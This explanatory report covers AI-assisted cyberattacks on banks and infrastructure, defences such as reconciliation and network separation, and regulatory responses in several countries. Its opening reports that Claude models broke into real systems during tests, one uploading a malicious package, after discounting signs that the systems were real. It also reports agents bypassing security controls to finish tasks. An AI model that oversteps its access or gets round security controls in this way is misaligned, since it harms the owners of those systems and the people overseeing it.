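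Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt to hide their actions.

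AI developers are the main source of information about what their agents did and why. They have better evidence than anyone else, but also a reason to describe an incident as a harmless mistake. A victim's logs can confirm which files the agent opened, but not what instructions it had or what its developer knew at the time. An outside investigator would need the developer's records as well as the victim's.

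Victims may learn of such an intrusion only if someone tells them, as in the Indian cases that nobody had noticed. If a victim notices one but nobody admits responsibility, the police may spend months looking for a criminal who does not exist. This is more likely when a small developer tests an open-weight model and keeps poor records.

An agent can also break the rules inside the organisation that uses it. *크라우드스트라이크 "알려진 AI해킹 빙산 일각...6개 에이전트 추적"* (방, 2026) reports that, over six months, CrowdStrike's platform recorded more detections of AI agents bypassing security controls to complete their assigned tasks than detections caused by people. A detection is only an alert, and many may have involved no harm, so this does not mean that agents now cause most breaches. But an investigator who finds signs of an intruder in an employee's account now has to consider whether the employee's own agent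 was responsible.

Claims Journal reports that insurers are reviewing whether an autonomous AI system fits their policies' definition of a cyber attacker, and who is liable when such a system causes a loss.

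## How are banks and infrastructure operators defending themselves?

Most defences against AI-assisted attacks are older than language models. An attack has several stages, and each defence makes one or two of them harder. The last column of the table shows what changes when AI agents work quickly and try many routes at once.

| Defence | Stage it interrupts | How it works | Effect of a fast, parallel attack |
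|---|---|---|---|
| Removing exposed services | Reconnaissance and entry | A scan cannot find a system that the internet cannot reach | Little, because agents have nothing to test |
| Faster patching | Entry | An update closes a flaw before an attacker uses it | Leaves less time to install each update |
| Stronger authentication | Entry and gaining privileges | A stolen password is not enough to log in | Little for staff, but programs that log in automatically remain a weak point |
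| Separation of networks | Moving between systems | A barrier blocks traffic between machines that have no need to communicate | Little, if the barrier has few exceptions |
| Round-the-clock monitoring | Every stage inside the network | Staff or software notice the intruder and cut off access | Much weaker if a person has to approve every response |
| Tested recovery | Disruption | Staff restore systems from copies the intruder could not reach | Little, but it cannot undo a theft |

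### What matters more when attacks are fast

Defences that are already in place when an attack begins are gaining the most importance, because they don't depend on anyone reacting in time. Crisanto and colleagues report CrowdStrike's finding that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, 65% faster than the year before. CrowdStrike sells monitoring and the figure comes from its own data, but even an hour would be too short for many firms to respond, because security staff who work nine to five on weekdays are on watch for only 40 of the 168 hours in a week.

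Forgotten systems become more dangerous when attackers can examine many systems in parallel. Suppose a lender has 20 systems on the internet, one of which has a serious flaw. An intruder with time to examine only three has a 15% chance of picking the flawed one, while a group of AI agents that examines all 20 will reach it. If nobody needs that system, switching it off solves the problem. CERT-In advises organisations in every sector to take such tools into account when they review their exposure, access controls and monitoring (IANS, *CERT-In warns of AI-driven cyberattacks targeting payment systems across sectors*, 2026).

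The Reserve Bank of India wants firms to keep an up-to-date inventory of their systems and the components in their software, according to KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI accelerated cyber threats and related safeguards* (2026). When someone finds a flaw in a common component, a firm can use the inventory to find the systems that contain it, then repair them or switch them off. The bank also wants firms to record, approve and track every repair they postpone, which makes it less likely that a firm will forget a repair and never make it.

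Patching quickly matters because attackers can study an update to find the flaw it fixes, and CERT-In has seen attackers' AI tools do this. The risk to a firm that delays can therefore rise on the day the update is released.

Monitoring is still necessary because some attacks will get past the other defences, but software has to take the first steps automatically. It can disconnect a suspicious laptop within seconds, and a person can review the decision afterwards. A false alarm would disconnect a machine unnecessarily, which is tolerable for one laptop but not for a bank's payment system. A bank may therefore want automatic responses for most machines and a person on call for the few that customers depend on.

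### Protecting the payment process

Payment companies often recognise a business customer by an API key, a secret code that the customer's software attaches to each instruction. Business Standard's *Banks push fintechs to plug fraud risks amid surge in digital payments* (2026) describes the risk that a thief who copies the key can send instructions that look just like the customer's. The customer stores the key on its own server, and the payment company carries out instructions that contain it without asking for a one-time password.

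Indian payment companies have responded by replacing keys more often and accepting instructions only from approved internet addresses. Both measures work well against a thief who copies a key and uses it elsewhere, but much less well against one who still has access to the customer's server and can read the new key and send instructions from the approved address.

Some banks have also asked the fintech companies they work with to register payment recipients more carefully and to restrict automatic payouts that no person checks. Business Standard relies on industry sources and one bank's email for this, so it is unclear how many banks have done it. The measures also make it harder for companies to pay thousands of people quickly, which is the purpose of automatic payouts. Large sums sent rapidly to accounts that have never received money before could be fraud or a lender's normal business.

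#### Limits and their limits

I4C, India's cybercrime centre, advises firms to list all their payment interfaces and switch off old, unused and test ones. It also advises them to set daily and per-transaction limits, verify the names and accounts of recipients, and watch for payments made at unusual speed, according to Free Press Journal's *I4C, CERT-In Warn Banks And Fintech Firms Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks*.

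The theft from the microfinance lender Spandana Sphoorty shows why one kind of payment limit is not enough. The company lost 78 million rupees to 82 accounts in a day, an average of about 950,000 rupees each. If each account received a single payment, a limit of 1 million rupees per transaction would have stopped none of them. A daily limit of 10 million rupees on total payments to new accounts would have prevented 87% of the loss. But a lender's new borrowers also have new accounts, so this limit could also block genuine loans. The company could reduce this problem by exempting payments that match a loan in a separate record.

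Small payments can also be a warning, because the attackers in India used them to test their access. A system that checks only large payments would miss these tests. If it also flagged several tiny payments to unfamiliar accounts, the bank could hold the larger payment that follows.

IANS reports that attackers there have also favoured weekends and holidays. A firm can keep someone on call who is allowed to stop payouts without first contacting a director. If it is too small for that, it can lower its automatic limits when the office closes, or hold first payments to new accounts until the next working day. Holding payments would be unpopular with borrowers who need money over the weekend.

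#### Checking the record behind a payment

Limits and API keys protect the payment instruction, but they don't help when an intruder has changed the supplier's account number and the firm pays the wrong account by its usual procedure. Here, CERT-In advises firms to compare payment instructions and important records with an independent record that nobody can alter through the same system (reconciliation), according to *CERT-In Advisory* (2026), a summary by the IT company KBY Technologies. Firms should also have someone independently verify changes to recipients, payment instructions and approval arrangements.

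In an invented example, a platform that pays a city's suppliers is due to send 4 million rupees to a road-repair company on Monday. On Friday evening, an intruder takes over an administrator's account on the platform, replaces the company's bank account number with that of a mule account, and uses a manager's stolen login to approve the change. On Monday, the payment passes every check on the platform because the invoice is genuine, the amount is right, and the person who approves the payment has the authority to do so.

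The city also keeps its own list of suppliers on a system that nobody can change from the platform. Before the money leaves, this system compares the account numbers, finds that they differ and holds the payment. A clerk phones the road company, using the number in the original contract because the intruder may have changed the one on the platform. The company says it has not changed banks. The city cancels the payment and asks the platform to suspend all others until staff have checked for more altered records.

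The intruder still controls the platform, but the payment must also match a record outside it. A third or fourth approver on the platform would add little, because the intruder could forge those approvals too. KBY Technologies reports that CERT-In warns of this weakness. The check also takes fairly little work, because the clerk has to make a call only when a supplier's details change.

The comparison would fail if the city's list copied its data from the platform every night, because by Monday both records would contain the false number.

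Copies of transaction records kept outside the main system, where nobody can delete them, also help after a theft. If an intruder deletes the originals, as in India, the bank can still trace the payments and ask other banks to freeze the receiving accounts.

### Keeping a plant running

Utilities can protect their office systems with most of the same defences as other companies. Their operational technology needs different treatment, because restarting a pump controller to install an update can interrupt the supply. In May 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and three other US agencies published *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, a short list of basic measures. It advises utilities to take their control systems off the public internet, replace default passwords, secure remote access, separate the control network from the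 office network, and practise running the plant by hand.

Utilities that separate their office and industrial networks usually keep some connection between them, because managers want to see how much water or power the plant is producing. A utility can pass this data through an intermediate server or use a device that physically allows data to travel only outwards. An intruder in the office network can then read production figures but cannot send commands to the plant. In Monterrey, where a password kept Claude out of the industrial systems, a one-way device would have been a stronger barrier because guessing passwords cannot defeat it.

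Utilities can't easily abolish remote access because outside engineers often maintain their equipment. They can keep a connection closed until an engineer asks for it, require a second proof of identity, restrict the engineer to one machine and close the connection when the work ends. Keeping connections short gives an automated attack less chance of finding one open.

Links to partners' networks need the same control. The attackers who stopped the Polish steam turbine came in through the plant's link to the electricity distributor. In January 2026 Britain's NCSC published *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology*, which advises operators to limit such connections, monitor them and prepare a plan for isolating the plant in an emergency. Operators need the plan in advance because cutting a link in a hurry can also cut off data the plant needs.

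Manual operation limits the harm when other measures fail. If operators can open a valve by hand and read a gauge on the pipe, an intruder who disables their screens won't necessarily stop the water. But this requires enough staff, and they have to practise. A company that once staffed every pumping station may now run 50 from one control room, and it can't send someone to all of them at once.

Operators also need to practise recovery. Staff at the Polish plant restored the controllers while the attackers were still in the network, so the attackers could have switched them off again. It is safer to isolate the plant and remove the intruder's access before restoring the controllers, though this takes longer and customers may be waiting for heat.

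### AI models in defenders' hands

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source programs. JPMorgan Chase was among the first partners, along with technology companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco. Crisanto and colleagues report that in June Anthropic expanded the programme to around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, the network banks use to exchange payment messages. OpenAI offers a similar arrangement for verified defenders, and has given some critical infrastructure operators a version of GPT-5.5 that refuses fewer legitimate security tasks.

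Membership shows that a bank had access to a strong model, but not how many flaws the bank found or repaired. Most of the published results come from technology companies.

| Organisation | Reported result or plan | What the report leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software | How many are now harmless |
| Cloudflare, an internet services company | Found about 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, around 400 of them serious | How many attackers could have used |
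| Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser | Monthly security fixes rose sixfold after the announcement of Mythos Preview | Whether users suffer fewer attacks |
| Hugging Face | AI detected the July intrusion and analysed more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days | How long the same work would really have taken without AI |
| Hana Bank | Promised a bigger security budget, more staff and AI-based security systems | Any result |

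The Firefox figure is the best evidence of a practical benefit because it counts flaws that have been fixed, and Aldasoro and colleagues, who report it, have no security product to sell. They leave open whether the faster pace will last or slow once Mozilla has fixed the flaws that current models can find. The Anthropic and Cloudflare results count flaws discovered, and both organisations have an interest in the programme's success.

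Hugging Face's experience shows that defenders can also use AI to sort through records after a break-in. A person would need a long time to read 17,000 log entries, and an agent inside the network can keep moving in the meantime. The claim that this analysis would take days by hand is an estimate, since nobody did it manually.

South Korean banks have mostly made promises so far. KB Kookmin's chief executive pledged more money and staff for protection against AI-powered attacks, Lee reports. Woori Bank, which had reported no leak, said it faced around 200 hacking attempts a day and considered itself lucky to have escaped. Luck is a plausible explanation, because failed attempts show little about how a bank would cope with a better one.

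Security companies' forecasts deserve more caution than any of these results. Crisanto and colleagues cite a CrowdStrike prediction that people will find more vulnerabilities in the next six months than in the last 30 years. Official lists added just over 100,000 flaws from the start of 2026 to mid-November. At that pace, they would add about 57,000 in six months, only slightly more than in all of 2025. Many discoveries may remain unpublished, but the public record does not support such a large jump.

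### Why finding a flaw does not fix it

In November, VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. It counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). On these figures, about 4% of the flaws had a recorded fix.

The true share of flaws repaired could be higher. Maintainers may have fixed some that the ledger does not yet mark as fixed, and some reports were probably recent. Banks also have little reason to announce repairs to their own private software. VulnCheck, for its part, benefits commercially if people believe that long lists of discoveries are of little help. Even so, Crisanto and colleagues note that Anthropic itself had earlier reported that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos Preview found were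 still unpatched. Both figures suggest that repair is the bottleneck.

Models have made finding software flaws much faster, but a maintainer still has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix and check that it doesn't break anything else. Many widely used programs depend on a few volunteers, who may receive hundreds of reports at once. Each organisation that uses the program then has to test the update with its own systems and install it, and a bank remains exposed to the flaw until it has done so.

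If a team can repair 20 flaws a month and a new model finds 100, the backlog grows by 80 a month. A model that finds 200 would only make it grow faster. The team would gain more from a tool that picks out the 20 most dangerous flaws, or one that writes and tests fixes. The number of flaws needing attention has already risen. Organisations published about 10 critical vulnerabilities a day from 2022 to 2025 and almost 20 a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. They caution that growth in the software industry and the research community also affects these counts.

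Banks take time to test patches because a faulty update to payment software could stop salaries from arriving, which might harm customers more than the flaw would have done that week. Crisanto and colleagues report that the Institute of International Finance, an industry association, argues that firms should patch outside their usual maintenance periods and that customers and regulators should tolerate more planned downtime. Banks would benefit from that tolerance, but the argument is sensible because an hour of announced maintenance on a Sunday is less disruptive than a sudden week-long outage.

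Some old systems will never be fixed. The maker may have closed, or the only engineer who understood the program may have retired. Factories and waterworks keep controllers for decades, and updating some of them would mean shutting down the plant. Finding another flaw in such a system is useful mainly because it shows the operator what to isolate. The operator can reduce the danger by putting the system behind a barrier, restricting who may connect to it and monitoring the remaining connections.

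### Does AI favour attack or defence?

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that defenders face higher costs than attackers because they have to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. If AI makes it cheaper to find and use that way in, the balance can shift towards attackers even when both sides adopt the technology equally fast. They also cite market intelligence that defenders may have to spend more on computing to detect and respond to a larger number of cheap attacks.

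As a hypothetical example, suppose a company has 100 systems and each has a 1% chance of containing a usable flaw. The chance that at least one does is 63%. If the company uses AI to find and repair half of the flaws, that falls to 39%, so an attacker who can check all 100 systems still has a good chance of getting in.

Once an intruder is inside, the advantage can shift to the defender, because the intruder has to avoid detection at every step and the defender needs to notice only one. If an intruder has to take five steps and has an 80% chance of going unnoticed at each, the chance of completing all five unseen is 33%. If better monitoring lowers the chance at each step to 60%, the total falls to 8%. This helps only if the company can react before the fifth step. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, but an intruder with a valid administrator's login may look normal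 at all of them.

Defenders can also examine their own source code, test their systems openly and give a model information that an attacker would have to steal. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that hacking suits AI models because each attempt clearly succeeds or fails, and that result can guide the model's next attempt. They note that defenders can use the same feedback. One repair to a shared program can protect everyone who installs it, while an attacker has to break into each victim separately.

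Investors' behaviour is inconclusive. Shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although one might expect a more dangerous world to increase demand for their products. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, many observers thought investors feared that existing products would become obsolete. The more hopeful explanation is that companies will need to buy less protection because AI models let them do more of their own security work.

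The evidence so far suggests that AI helps defenders most when they control the software, can pay for repairs and can deliver updates quickly. Mozilla can do all of this with Firefox, but a regional water company with 20-year-old controllers can do little of it, whichever AI model it uses. AI may therefore make the best-protected organisations safer while leaving the others easier to attack.

### Small firms and shared suppliers

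Small firms have less money and fewer staff for security. Staffing one security post around the clock takes at least 4.2 full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours and a normal working week has 40. Holidays and sickness raise that to about five or six. A savings bank or village water company may have no full-time security employee. Cheap attacks also make such firms more attractive targets than they used to be.

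Access to better models would help small firms less than it would help a large bank, because small firms have fewer staff to check the findings and make the repairs. Research cited by Aldasoro and colleagues found that firms are most resilient when they combine AI tools with their own AI development, which few small firms can afford.

Small firms can still do a lot cheaply. They can switch off systems they don't use, require a second proof of identity for staff logins, and phone suppliers to confirm any apparent change of bank. Most have to rely on an outside provider for monitoring and updates, and many firms often share the same one.

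Sharing a cloud provider can help banks and infrastructure operators, because a company with hundreds of security engineers can repair a flaw for thousands of customers in an evening. However, an intruder who breaks into that company may also be able to reach all of those customers. CERT-In therefore advises service providers to keep their clients' systems separate and limit the powers of administrator accounts, according to KBY Technologies. Clients should agree in advance on who can see the logs, how to suspend payments, and when the provider must warn them about an attack on another client.

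Shared suppliers also weaken the incentive to look for flaws. If 500 banks use the same program, the bank that pays to examine it gets only a small part of the benefit, and the other 499 get the rest without paying. For this reason, Aldasoro and colleagues expect firms to spend too little on finding and reporting flaws, and they recommend coordinated scanning and information sharing.

AI companies are themselves becoming shared suppliers. On 12 June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, until 1 July. A bank outside the United States that relied on one of these models to find vulnerabilities would have had to stop searching or switch to another model for almost three weeks.

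## What are regulators, governments and AI companies doing?

Financial supervisors are mostly telling banks to do familiar security work faster. South Korea is also preparing tougher penalties for firms that neglect it. The US government and the AI companies have tried to control who can use the most capable models.

### Why supervisors fear a system-wide attack

A bank can repair its own systems but has little control over the software, cloud services and suppliers it shares with other banks. In a June 2026 IMF note, Adrian and colleagues see this sharing as the main way AI could threaten financial stability. Attackers could find a flaw in a widely used program and exploit it at many institutions before most have installed a fix.

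Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in a given year. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that ten or more banks have an outage in the same year is less than one in ten million. If the only cause is a program that all 100 use, there is a 1% chance that every bank stops at once. Both cases average one bank outage a year, but when only one bank fails, its customers can still pay with a card from another.

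Banks with different software can still depend on the same cloud company. An outage at one bank can also spread to others, because a bank that does not receive the payments it expects may be unable to make its own. Adrian and colleagues therefore advise central banks to include cyberattacks in their plans for emergency lending.

They consider poorer countries more exposed because banks there use the same global software but have fewer people to update it. Some of these banks also rely on small suppliers for custom software. AI models may be less effective against this unfamiliar software, but its makers tend to take longer to fix flaws.

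No attack of this kind has happened yet. The South Korean intrusions affected 37 firms in about five weeks, but regulators have not publicly traced them to one shared flaw or reported any interruption to banking services.

Adrian and colleagues recommend that supervisors monitor AI-enabled threats, find out which firms depend on the same cloud and AI companies, and coordinate with sectors such as energy and telecoms. They also want supervisors to run exercises that simulate several banks and a shared supplier failing together, and the cash shortages that could follow. Finally, they call for standard incident reports, international cooperation, and enough money and expert staff to keep up.

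In a September paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Crisanto and colleagues found that supervisors were generally reinforcing existing rules rather than writing separate ones for AI attacks. A British group of financial firms and authorities expects the time allowed for repairs to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours. For banks that use AI agents themselves, Crisanto and colleagues suggest adding a list of the agents, a log of what they do, human approval for high-impact actions and a reliable way to stop the agents.

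This approach fits the evidence that most attackers still use old weaknesses. But it relies on firms doing work that many have already put off.

### What inspectors found in South Korea

By 8 October, South Korean regulators had reviewed 555 financial firms across 12 areas of security and found faults at 130 of them (23.4%), Park reports. Common faults included missing security updates, poor oversight of systems that their makers no longer support, no round-the-clock monitoring, and weak login checks on systems that outsiders can reach. The faults were relatively widespread among electronic finance companies and online investment firms. Electronic finance companies were also the largest group among the 37 firms that had reported intrusions by early November.

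The true number of deficient firms may be higher than 130. *이찬진, 금융사 '해킹' CEO 책임 강조⋯'매출 3%' 과징금 추진* (성, 2026) reports that after the attacks began, the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS), which inspects financial firms, had them check themselves against an emergency list. If that figure comes from those checks, it leaves out faults in systems that firms had forgotten they owned.

The Financial Services Commission (FSC) told firms on 4 October to close unnecessary internet connections and look for missing login checks. A month later its chairman, Lee Eog-weon, complained that intrusions had continued, in some cases at firms whose sister companies had already suffered one. Some of these intrusions may have happened before the instruction but been discovered afterwards. The 130 deficient firms are better evidence of neglect, because regulators had issued repeated warnings after earlier incidents,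 including a large data breach at Lotte Card in 2025. Lee also admitted to parliament that the government's response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas", *The Korea Times* reported.

In November, the FSC ordered a second, more thorough check of about 580 firms. Firms must record what they examined and why they judged it safe, and inspectors will visit those whose work looks careless, according to 도 (2026), in *이억원 "보안은 CEO 책임"⋯금융권 연쇄 해킹에 경영진 정조준 [종합]*. 조 (2026), in *'금융권 47.3만건 유출'...이억원 "보안부실은 경영실패...경영진 책임 묻겠다*, gives two deadlines: the end of November for systems on firms' existing lists, and the end of December for unlisted systems. The check of unlisted systems may find more, because the attackers often got in through systems that nobody was watching closely.

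The FSC also wants to make some of this permanent. On 18 November it published a draft regulation that would make firms with at least 2 trillion won (about $1.5 billion) in assets and at least 300 permanent employees check for vulnerabilities twice a year instead of once (류, 2026, *대형 금융사 보안점검 연 2회로 늘린다…모든 IT자산 관리대상에*). Every firm under the electronic finance law, whatever its size, would have to find and list all its IT systems. The FSC hopes for the regulation to take effect in the first quarter of 2027.

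The list will probably help more than the extra check, because a firm can use it whenever someone discovers a flaw, while a flaw that appears the day after a check could go unfixed for six months.

### Should executives pay for poor security?

Lee Eog-weon called security a core management task that chief executives must answer for personally. Under the FSC's plan, firms must immediately cut unnecessary outside connections, and the chief executive is responsible for the safety of the rest.

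The head of the FSS supports a bill that would allow fines of up to 3% of revenue when a firm suffers a hack because it neglected basic controls or known flaws. A company with annual revenue of 1 trillion won could be fined up to 30 billion won, about 30 times what thieves reportedly stole from all the affected firms together. The bill had not become law by early December. A separate draft law on digital assets would allow fines of up to 10% of revenue for cryptocurrency businesses that break IT safety rules. It would also make them compensate customers for hacking losses even when the business was not at fault, 파이낸셜뉴스 reports.

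Large fines give executives a reason to pay for work that customers never see. A bank that postpones repairs keeps the savings, while its customers bear much of the risk of fraud. Even before the bill passes, the FSS may vary firms' supervision fees to encourage them to spend more on security.

Lim Jong-in, who chairs an AI committee at Soongsil University, argues that fines and stricter rules will not be enough because companies cannot manage these threats alone. In an interview for Lee (2026), in *[INTERVIEW] Fines won't fix problem*, Lim called for a task force under the president's office that would include the intelligence service and the science ministry.

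Fines could also discourage firms from looking for break-ins, since a firm that finds one may have to pay. The FSC has promised to take into account firms' voluntary efforts to find and fix weaknesses. That promise would be more convincing if the law stated how much a firm could reduce its fine by reporting early.

### The argument over network separation

Since 2013, South Korean financial firms have had to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. The government introduced the rule after a cyberattack paralysed computers at several banks and broadcasters. The separation limits an intruder's route to important systems, but also makes it hard for banks to use the strongest AI models, which mostly run on their providers' computers. A bank cannot easily use such a model to examine internal software or monitor logs held on a network with no outside connection.

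The FSC began granting exemptions for security work in June. A trial showed that advanced models could examine millions of lines of code within hours and find flaws regardless of the skill of the staff using them, according to 도 (2026), in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*. In September, the FSC lowered the size requirements for a second round, which made 75 firms eligible for 15 places. The account of the trial gives no figures for how many of the flaws were real or how many the firms repaired.

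A lawmaker, Park Min-gyu, told parliament that only 20 of 49 eligible firms had applied for an exemption. Park blamed the one-year limit, because few firms want to pay for a system they may soon have to switch off (도 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 이억원 금융위원장 "AI 공격은 AI로 막아야"⋯망분리 완화 추진*).

The attacks made officials keener on AI defences but more nervous about easing the network-separation rule that restricts them. On 6 October, 박 and 조 (2026), in *AI는 AI로 맞선다더니… 무더기 해킹사고에 망분리 속도조절 [AI 해킹 후폭풍]*, accused the authorities of inconsistency because the FSC's chairman had just called for AI defences while regulators were slowing the rule change that would allow them. A month later, the FSC announced a task force to plan a gradual end to the rule by the first quarter of 2027. On 1 December, it said it would lift the rule for firms with advanced security, 도 reports.

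Supporters of easing network separation argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers. But Hwang Suk-jin of Dongguk University, interviewed in *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026), says that every new outside connection gives hackers another opportunity. Hwang would keep separation but vary its strictness with the importance of the systems and data.

The autumn attacks do not settle the debate over network separation. 이데일리's *금융위, 신한·하나·우리·카뱅 등 10개사 망분리 완화…AI 활용 허용* (2026) named Shinhan and Hana among ten firms due to receive the first exemptions, and both later reported leaks. But the intruders at Shinhan used a service for loan brokers, who need outside access to it whether or not the bank has an exemption. Separation may have kept the intruders out of more important systems, but no published finding shows that it did.

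An advantage of Hwang's proposal is that a bank could start with the least dangerous connections. It could send an outside model a copy of its software to examine while keeping the ledger of customers' accounts disconnected. The bank could instead run an open-weight model inside the separated network. This model would be somewhat less capable, but the bank's code and logs would stay inside that network.

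Neither option helps small lenders much. According to Park Min-gyu, savings banks have about six security employees on average. They have no time to use a model, even if they are allowed to connect to one. The FSC plans a shared service that would use AI to search smaller firms' systems for weaknesses and suggest repairs, which would probably help them more than that permission.

### Rules, guidance and warnings elsewhere

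APRA (2026), which supervises Australian banks, insurers and pension funds, sent those firms a letter in April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. APRA named Mythos as an example of the models that could increase cyber threats, and told firms to install updates promptly and close known vulnerabilities. Most of the letter, however, is about firms' own use of AI. APRA had found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations, and that firms had not adapted their login controls to AI agents.

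APRA threatened enforcement against firms that fail to manage AI risks, but when it announced its letter, it said it was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage". APRA can use the letter to explain what it expects under standards that already bind firms.

Most of the measures elsewhere are also advice:

| Place | Measure | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | APRA's letter of April 2026 | No new rule, but APRA can enforce existing standards |
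| United Kingdom | Joint statement by the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury, May 2026 | Guidance |
| European Union | Digital Operational Resilience Act, in effect since January 2025 | Yes, for financial firms; it covers IT failures and attacks of all kinds |
| European Union | European Central Bank's letter to bank chief executives, and a warning from the European Systemic Risk Board, 2026 | No new rule |
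| United States | Executive order on AI innovation and security, June 2026 | It directs government agencies; AI companies cooperate voluntarily |
| India | Advisories from CERT-In and the Reserve Bank of India, 2026 | Mainly advice |
| South Korea | Draft regulation on vulnerability checks and lists of systems | Not yet |

The EU has the strongest rules in the table, though lawmakers wrote them before the recent jump in models' abilities. They can still apply to an AI-assisted attack, because they require a bank to keep its services running whatever tools the attacker used. Advice is quicker to issue and easier to change than rules, but firms that ignored earlier warnings may also ignore new ones.

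Some supervisors have changed how they work without changing the rules. Germany's BaFin is setting up a division for short, targeted IT inspections, according to Crisanto and colleagues. Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore have brought supervisors and firms together in groups that share information about AI threats. These groups could help when an attacker moves from bank to bank, if the first victim reports quickly and the others act on the report.

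#### Does anyone have to report that an attacker used AI?

None of the national measures that Crisanto and colleagues describe requires a bank to report whether an attacker used AI. Many countries require firms to report serious incidents. CERT-In's 2022 directions, for example, require Indian organisations to report many kinds of incident within six hours. But a victim can comply with such rules by describing only what happened to its systems.

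The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents involving those models to the authorities. The Act defines serious incidents by the harm they cause, such as serious disruption of critical infrastructure, so a theft of customer records may not qualify. Developers also can't report attacks they haven't detected.

Adrian and colleagues recommend that financial firms report incidents promptly, in a standard form that covers which functions an attack affected and which suppliers those functions depended on. They want authorities to spot weaknesses that many firms share, including weaknesses in AI tools. They do not propose a duty to identify the attacker's tools.

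Such a duty would produce better statistics only if the form were well designed. A bank that has to answer yes or no within hours will often guess. The form could instead offer "unknown", ask what evidence points to AI, and let the bank correct its answer once investigators have examined the attacker's servers.

### How AI companies try to stop misuse

The simplest measure is to close an attacker's account, as Anthropic did with the 832 accounts in its study. This ends one person's access until they open another account or switch to another company's model. It works best when the company acts early.

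Misuse filters are meant to block harmful requests before the model answers them, and models can also refuse requests themselves. Crisanto and colleagues report that in the campaign against Mexican government agencies, Claude questioned whether the work was legitimate, asked for evidence of permission and declined to write some tools. The refusals slowed the attacker, who still broke into nine agencies.

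Filters also block some honest users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, it routed some requests to a weaker model, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. An honest user whose request the filter wrongly flags then gets a poorer answer instead of none.

Identity checks let a company treat known defenders differently. In February, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security workers fewer refusals while keeping safeguards against clearly harmful use. To get this access, a criminal would have to deceive OpenAI about their identity or take over a verified user's account. Stolen login sessions already make account takeover a realistic danger, so OpenAI also has to monitor what verified users do.

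AI companies also publish reports on the misuse they find. These reports help other companies recognise the same attackers, especially when they include technical traces, as Anthropic's September report did for several cases. Publication is voluntary, so each company decides which failures to disclose.

Anthropic took the most drastic measure in April, when it withheld Mythos Preview from the public. Some critics accused the company of stirring up fear to attract attention. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic had used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI 30 times. The count doesn't establish whether the danger is real. The UK AI Security Institute's tests are better evidence, and they support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable.

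A more practical weakness of the restriction was that Anthropic could not make its competitors adopt it. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a similarly capable model, to the public 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

### The US government steps in

The United States at first chose a voluntary arrangement. The June executive order called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order expressly did not require companies to get a licence. It also set up a clearing house, called Gold Eagle, to coordinate the discovery and repair of flaws in critical infrastructure.

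On 12 June, the US government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, three days after their release. Officials were concerned that users could bypass a safeguard and use Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities. Crisanto and colleagues describe the order as a ban on foreign users, but they also report that the Commerce Secretary later let about 100 vetted US organisations use Mythos 5, which suggests that many American customers had lost access too. The government lifted the controls on 1 July, after Anthropic added a safeguard that addressed the officials' concern.

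On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Lawfare reports that OpenAI limited the release at the government's request, and argues that this is in practice a licensing system. OpenAI may have found the request hard to refuse, because a competitor had just lost two products.

The episode showed that a government can force a company to fix a safeguard within weeks. On 24 June, while the controls were still in force, an official at APRA, Australia's prudential regulator, warned that decisions by foreign governments could cut financial firms off from AI models they relied on. The Information reported in November that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders cannot judge whether officials apply the same standard to every company.

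Other governments have concentrated on testing. Britain's AI Security Institute already evaluates new models, and the European Commission plans to be able to test their cyber abilities itself in 2027. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international coordination on testing models before release. Without such coordination, a bank in one country may face attacks with a model that only another country's officials have examined.

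### What restrictions cannot reach

Account bans, filters and identity checks work only where a company controls access to the model. A developer cannot recall copies of an open-weight model after publishing it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, which is roughly how long a restriction can remain effective. At that pace, open models would match Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, between early August and early November that year, or later if its jump in ability widened the gap.

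A delay of a few months still helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. The slow pace of repairs under Project Glasswing suggests that defenders are using only part of that time.

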